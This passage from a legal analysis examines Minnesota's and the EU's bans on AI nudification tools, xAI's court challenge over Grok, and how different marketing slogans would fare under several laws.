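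The law exempts services that require a user's "technical skill", meaning that a human creator applies substantial skill and judgment to the result. The legislature presumably wanted to spare traditional photo editors. But some photo editors now include AI features, so a court might have to apply the exemption one feature at a time.

### xAI's challenge

xAI sued Minnesota in late July 2026, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. It said the law could make a realistic image of a shirtless man illegal, and gave the example of an AI picture of two American politicians, JB Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. It also objected that a developer could be liable without knowing what a user had done, even if it banned nudification and enforced the ban. If users made 100,000 such images, the penalties could reach $50 billion, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to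 block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*.

Minnesota replied that the law regulates what a tool does, not what anyone says. It relied on *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which a federal appeals court upheld Section 1201. The plaintiffs had pointed out that a teacher might want to break a DVD's encryption to show part of a film in class. The court answered that the teacher could use a DVD player with a fast-forward button. Minnesota argued that, similarly, an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one.

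This is a good answer about consenting adults, but the state's answer about satire is less clear. The state said that xAI's example of a politician as a shirtless strongman would be acceptable if somebody made it with a program like Photoshop, which implies that Grok could not lawfully make it. The state then said that the law "fully exempts parody and satire" because nobody would mistake a parody for a real photograph. But some satire is realistic, and a convincing picture of a shirtless politician could fall within the law's wording.

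xAI's own description of Grok also caused it trouble. When it sued Terry Harwood, xAI called Grok a neutral tool, and in the Minnesota case it described the output as images "that users create". Minnesota argued that if the users are the ones speaking, xAI has no speech of its own to protect. That argument could also hurt the state. The law leaves Section 230 intact, and if users create the pictures, xAI can more plausibly claim that Section 230 protects it.

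Judge Donovan Frank did not rule on the free-speech question. On July 31, he refused to suspend the law before it took effect, because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it before asking for emergency help (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). On September 4, he refused a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law during the case. To get one, a company normally has to show that it will otherwise suffer harm that a court can't repair later. Frank wrote that if xAI had "genuinely feared irreparable harm", it would have acted sooner.

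By then, xAI had already changed how Grok worked in Minnesota (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*). Frank also found that the public interest strongly favoured the state, which was trying to prevent a harm that xAI did not dispute. But he called the constitutional issues "complex" and said he would consider them fully when he ruled on the state's motion to dismiss. He left open the possibility of a permanent injunction (MLex, 2026, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*).

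Frank turned xAI down again on September 9 (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, 2026). On October 2, however, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and nearby states, put the law on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026).

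xAI therefore lost in the trial court and won, for now, on appeal. Appeals judges usually consider whether a company is likely to win before granting this kind of order, so they may see a serious problem with the law. They may instead have been worried about the size of the penalties. xAI also has the support of the US Justice Department, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. No court has yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

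The hold might also be narrower than reported. xAI originally asked Frank to block enforcement only against xAI, and its only opponent in the case is the attorney general. An order against the attorney general does not ordinarily stop a private person from suing, so a Minnesota victim could try to bring her own claim while xAI's appeal continues, though xAI would raise the same constitutional objections against her.

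Whether the advertising rule survives probably depends on whether the rest of the law does. If Minnesota can ban nudification services, advertisements for them promote something illegal and have no First Amendment protection. Minnesota's brief mentions *Casbah v. Thone* (1981), in which the Eighth Circuit itself upheld a ban on advertising drug paraphernalia that covered even advertisements only partly intended to sell it. But if Minnesota cannot ban the services, the advertisements would be for lawful services, and the state would need evidence that they cause harm.

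### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in its instructions, technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials and statements". A company that advertises a chatbot for ranking job applicants will therefore struggle to argue that it is only a writing assistant, and would face the many extra duties that the Act attaches to recruitment as a high-risk use.

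The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". Providers of high-risk systems will have to plan for the risks of such misuse as well as those of the intended use. Under these definitions, a developer that advertises its tool for undressing people makes that the intended purpose, so it can't call such use misuse. But an ordinary image generator is not on the Act's list of high-risk systems, so the definitions would do little by themselves to help the classmate.

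A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act adds two practices to the list of those the Act bans outright, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). One concerns child sexual abuse material. The other concerns AI systems that produce realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Both bans began to apply on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

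Unlike Minnesota's law, the European ban depends on consent, so it does not cover AI nudes of people who agreed to them. It is also more lenient toward developers who try to prevent abuse. According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), providers can place such systems on the market if they have adequate technical safeguards. The standard for adequacy is still unsettled, since the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). As in Minnesota, a developer cannot avoid the ban by toning down its marketing.

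The AI Act does not give victims a right to damages. The classmate could instead seek damages under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, so she would not have to argue over whether software is a product, which American courts have not settled.

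Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person "is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's "presentation" and its "reasonably foreseeable use". Lawyers commonly read "presentation" to include advertising. The word also appears in the 1985 directive that the new one replaces.

A company that advertises a product as safe raises the level of safety people can expect, which strengthens the claim of anyone the product injures. The slogan "undress anyone" should not lower that level in the classmate's case, though a developer might argue that nobody who reads it expects a filter. The directive measures safety by what the public at large can expect, not by what a particular customer wants, and the public includes the people in the photographs. The slogan also helps the classmate's claim by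 making the harmful use foreseeable.

Two other rules in the directive would help her. A company's liability does not shrink because someone else's act also caused the damage, so the developer could not reduce what it owed her by blaming the student. And a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. She could argue that the new ban on nudification is such a requirement. The developer would reply that the ban protects dignity and privacy, not safety. No court has decided the question.

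Her claim could still fail because the directive covers psychological harm only if it is "medically recognised". She would probably need a diagnosis such as depression. Humiliation would not be enough, even if it made her stop attending her course.

### One tool, three slogans

Suppose the developer of the image tool is choosing between three slogans for the same tool. It can draw anything, edits uploaded photographs, and has no filter to stop users from digitally undressing real people.

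"Fewer refusals" describes a capability that many people want for lawful reasons, and it doesn't mention pictures or nudity. "Spicy mode" promotes sexual content, most of which is legal if the people shown are imaginary or have agreed to it. "Undress anyone" promotes the misuse itself, because "anyone" includes people who have not agreed. Nudification services have advertised on mainstream social media with a similar slogan, "Undress Any Girl You Want", according to testimony that Minnesota cited in its brief.

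The table shows which laws each slogan would trigger. The older American statutes don't cover fake nudes, so their rows show what would happen if a legislature banned creating nudes of real people without their consent and copied the statute's wording.

| Law | "Fewer refusals" | "Spicy mode" | "Undress anyone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worded like Section 1201: "marketed" for the illegal use | No | Probably not | Yes |
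| Worded like Section 2512: the advertisement "promotes the use" | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Worded like the drug-paraphernalia statute: advertising is evidence of what the item is for | Very weak evidence | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
| Minnesota's ban on providing the service (on hold) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minnesota's ban on advertising the service (on hold) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act's ban on nudification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
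| EU Product Liability Directive | Defect claim possible; slogan adds little | Defect claim possible; slogan adds something | Defect claim possible; slogan is strong evidence of foreseeable use |

Under the paraphernalia wording, even the slogan "undress anyone" would not settle a case. The developer could show that most customers use the tool to draw landscapes, and a court would have to weigh this against the slogan. Under the wording of Section 1201 or 2512, evidence of this other use would not help the developer.

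If the developer adds a filter that reliably blocks nudes of real people, every "yes" in the Minnesota and European rows becomes "no", including the one under "undress anyone". That slogan would then be false, so disappointed customers might bring a deception claim against the developer, though few people would want to.

"Spicy mode" is the hardest slogan to judge because its meaning depends on the rest of the promotion. A launch video that shows invented characters promotes lawful adult content. If the video instead shows a celebrity's photograph turning into a nude, or if the button appears only after a user uploads a picture of someone, a court could reasonably find that the developer marketed the mode for undressing real people. Grok falls between these cases because xAI's known promotion of spicy mode mentioned nudity but not real people.

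A requirement that the seller knew, or had reason to know, of the misuse would also do little to distinguish the cases. SpaceX listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk in its IPO documents, according to press coverage that Minnesota cited, and it set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in lawsuits. The documents show that the company knew about the danger, but not that it promoted the mode for undressing real people.

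A legislature could cover more borderline promotion with a looser test, such as whether an advertisement *appears* to encourage the misuse, as Illinois did for gun advertising. But it would also cover more advertising for lawful uses. California's law on gun advertisements that appeared attractive to minors had constitutional problems partly for this reason. A law limited to advertisements that expressly promote undressing people without their consent would be much easier to defend in court, though it probably wouldn't cover "spicy mode".

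These laws also give developers different incentives. Under a law worded like Section 1201, a developer can stop advertising that the tool will "undress anyone", call it "spicy" instead and still leave out the filter. Under Minnesota's law or the European ban, the developer has to fix the tool because renaming it isn't enough to comply.
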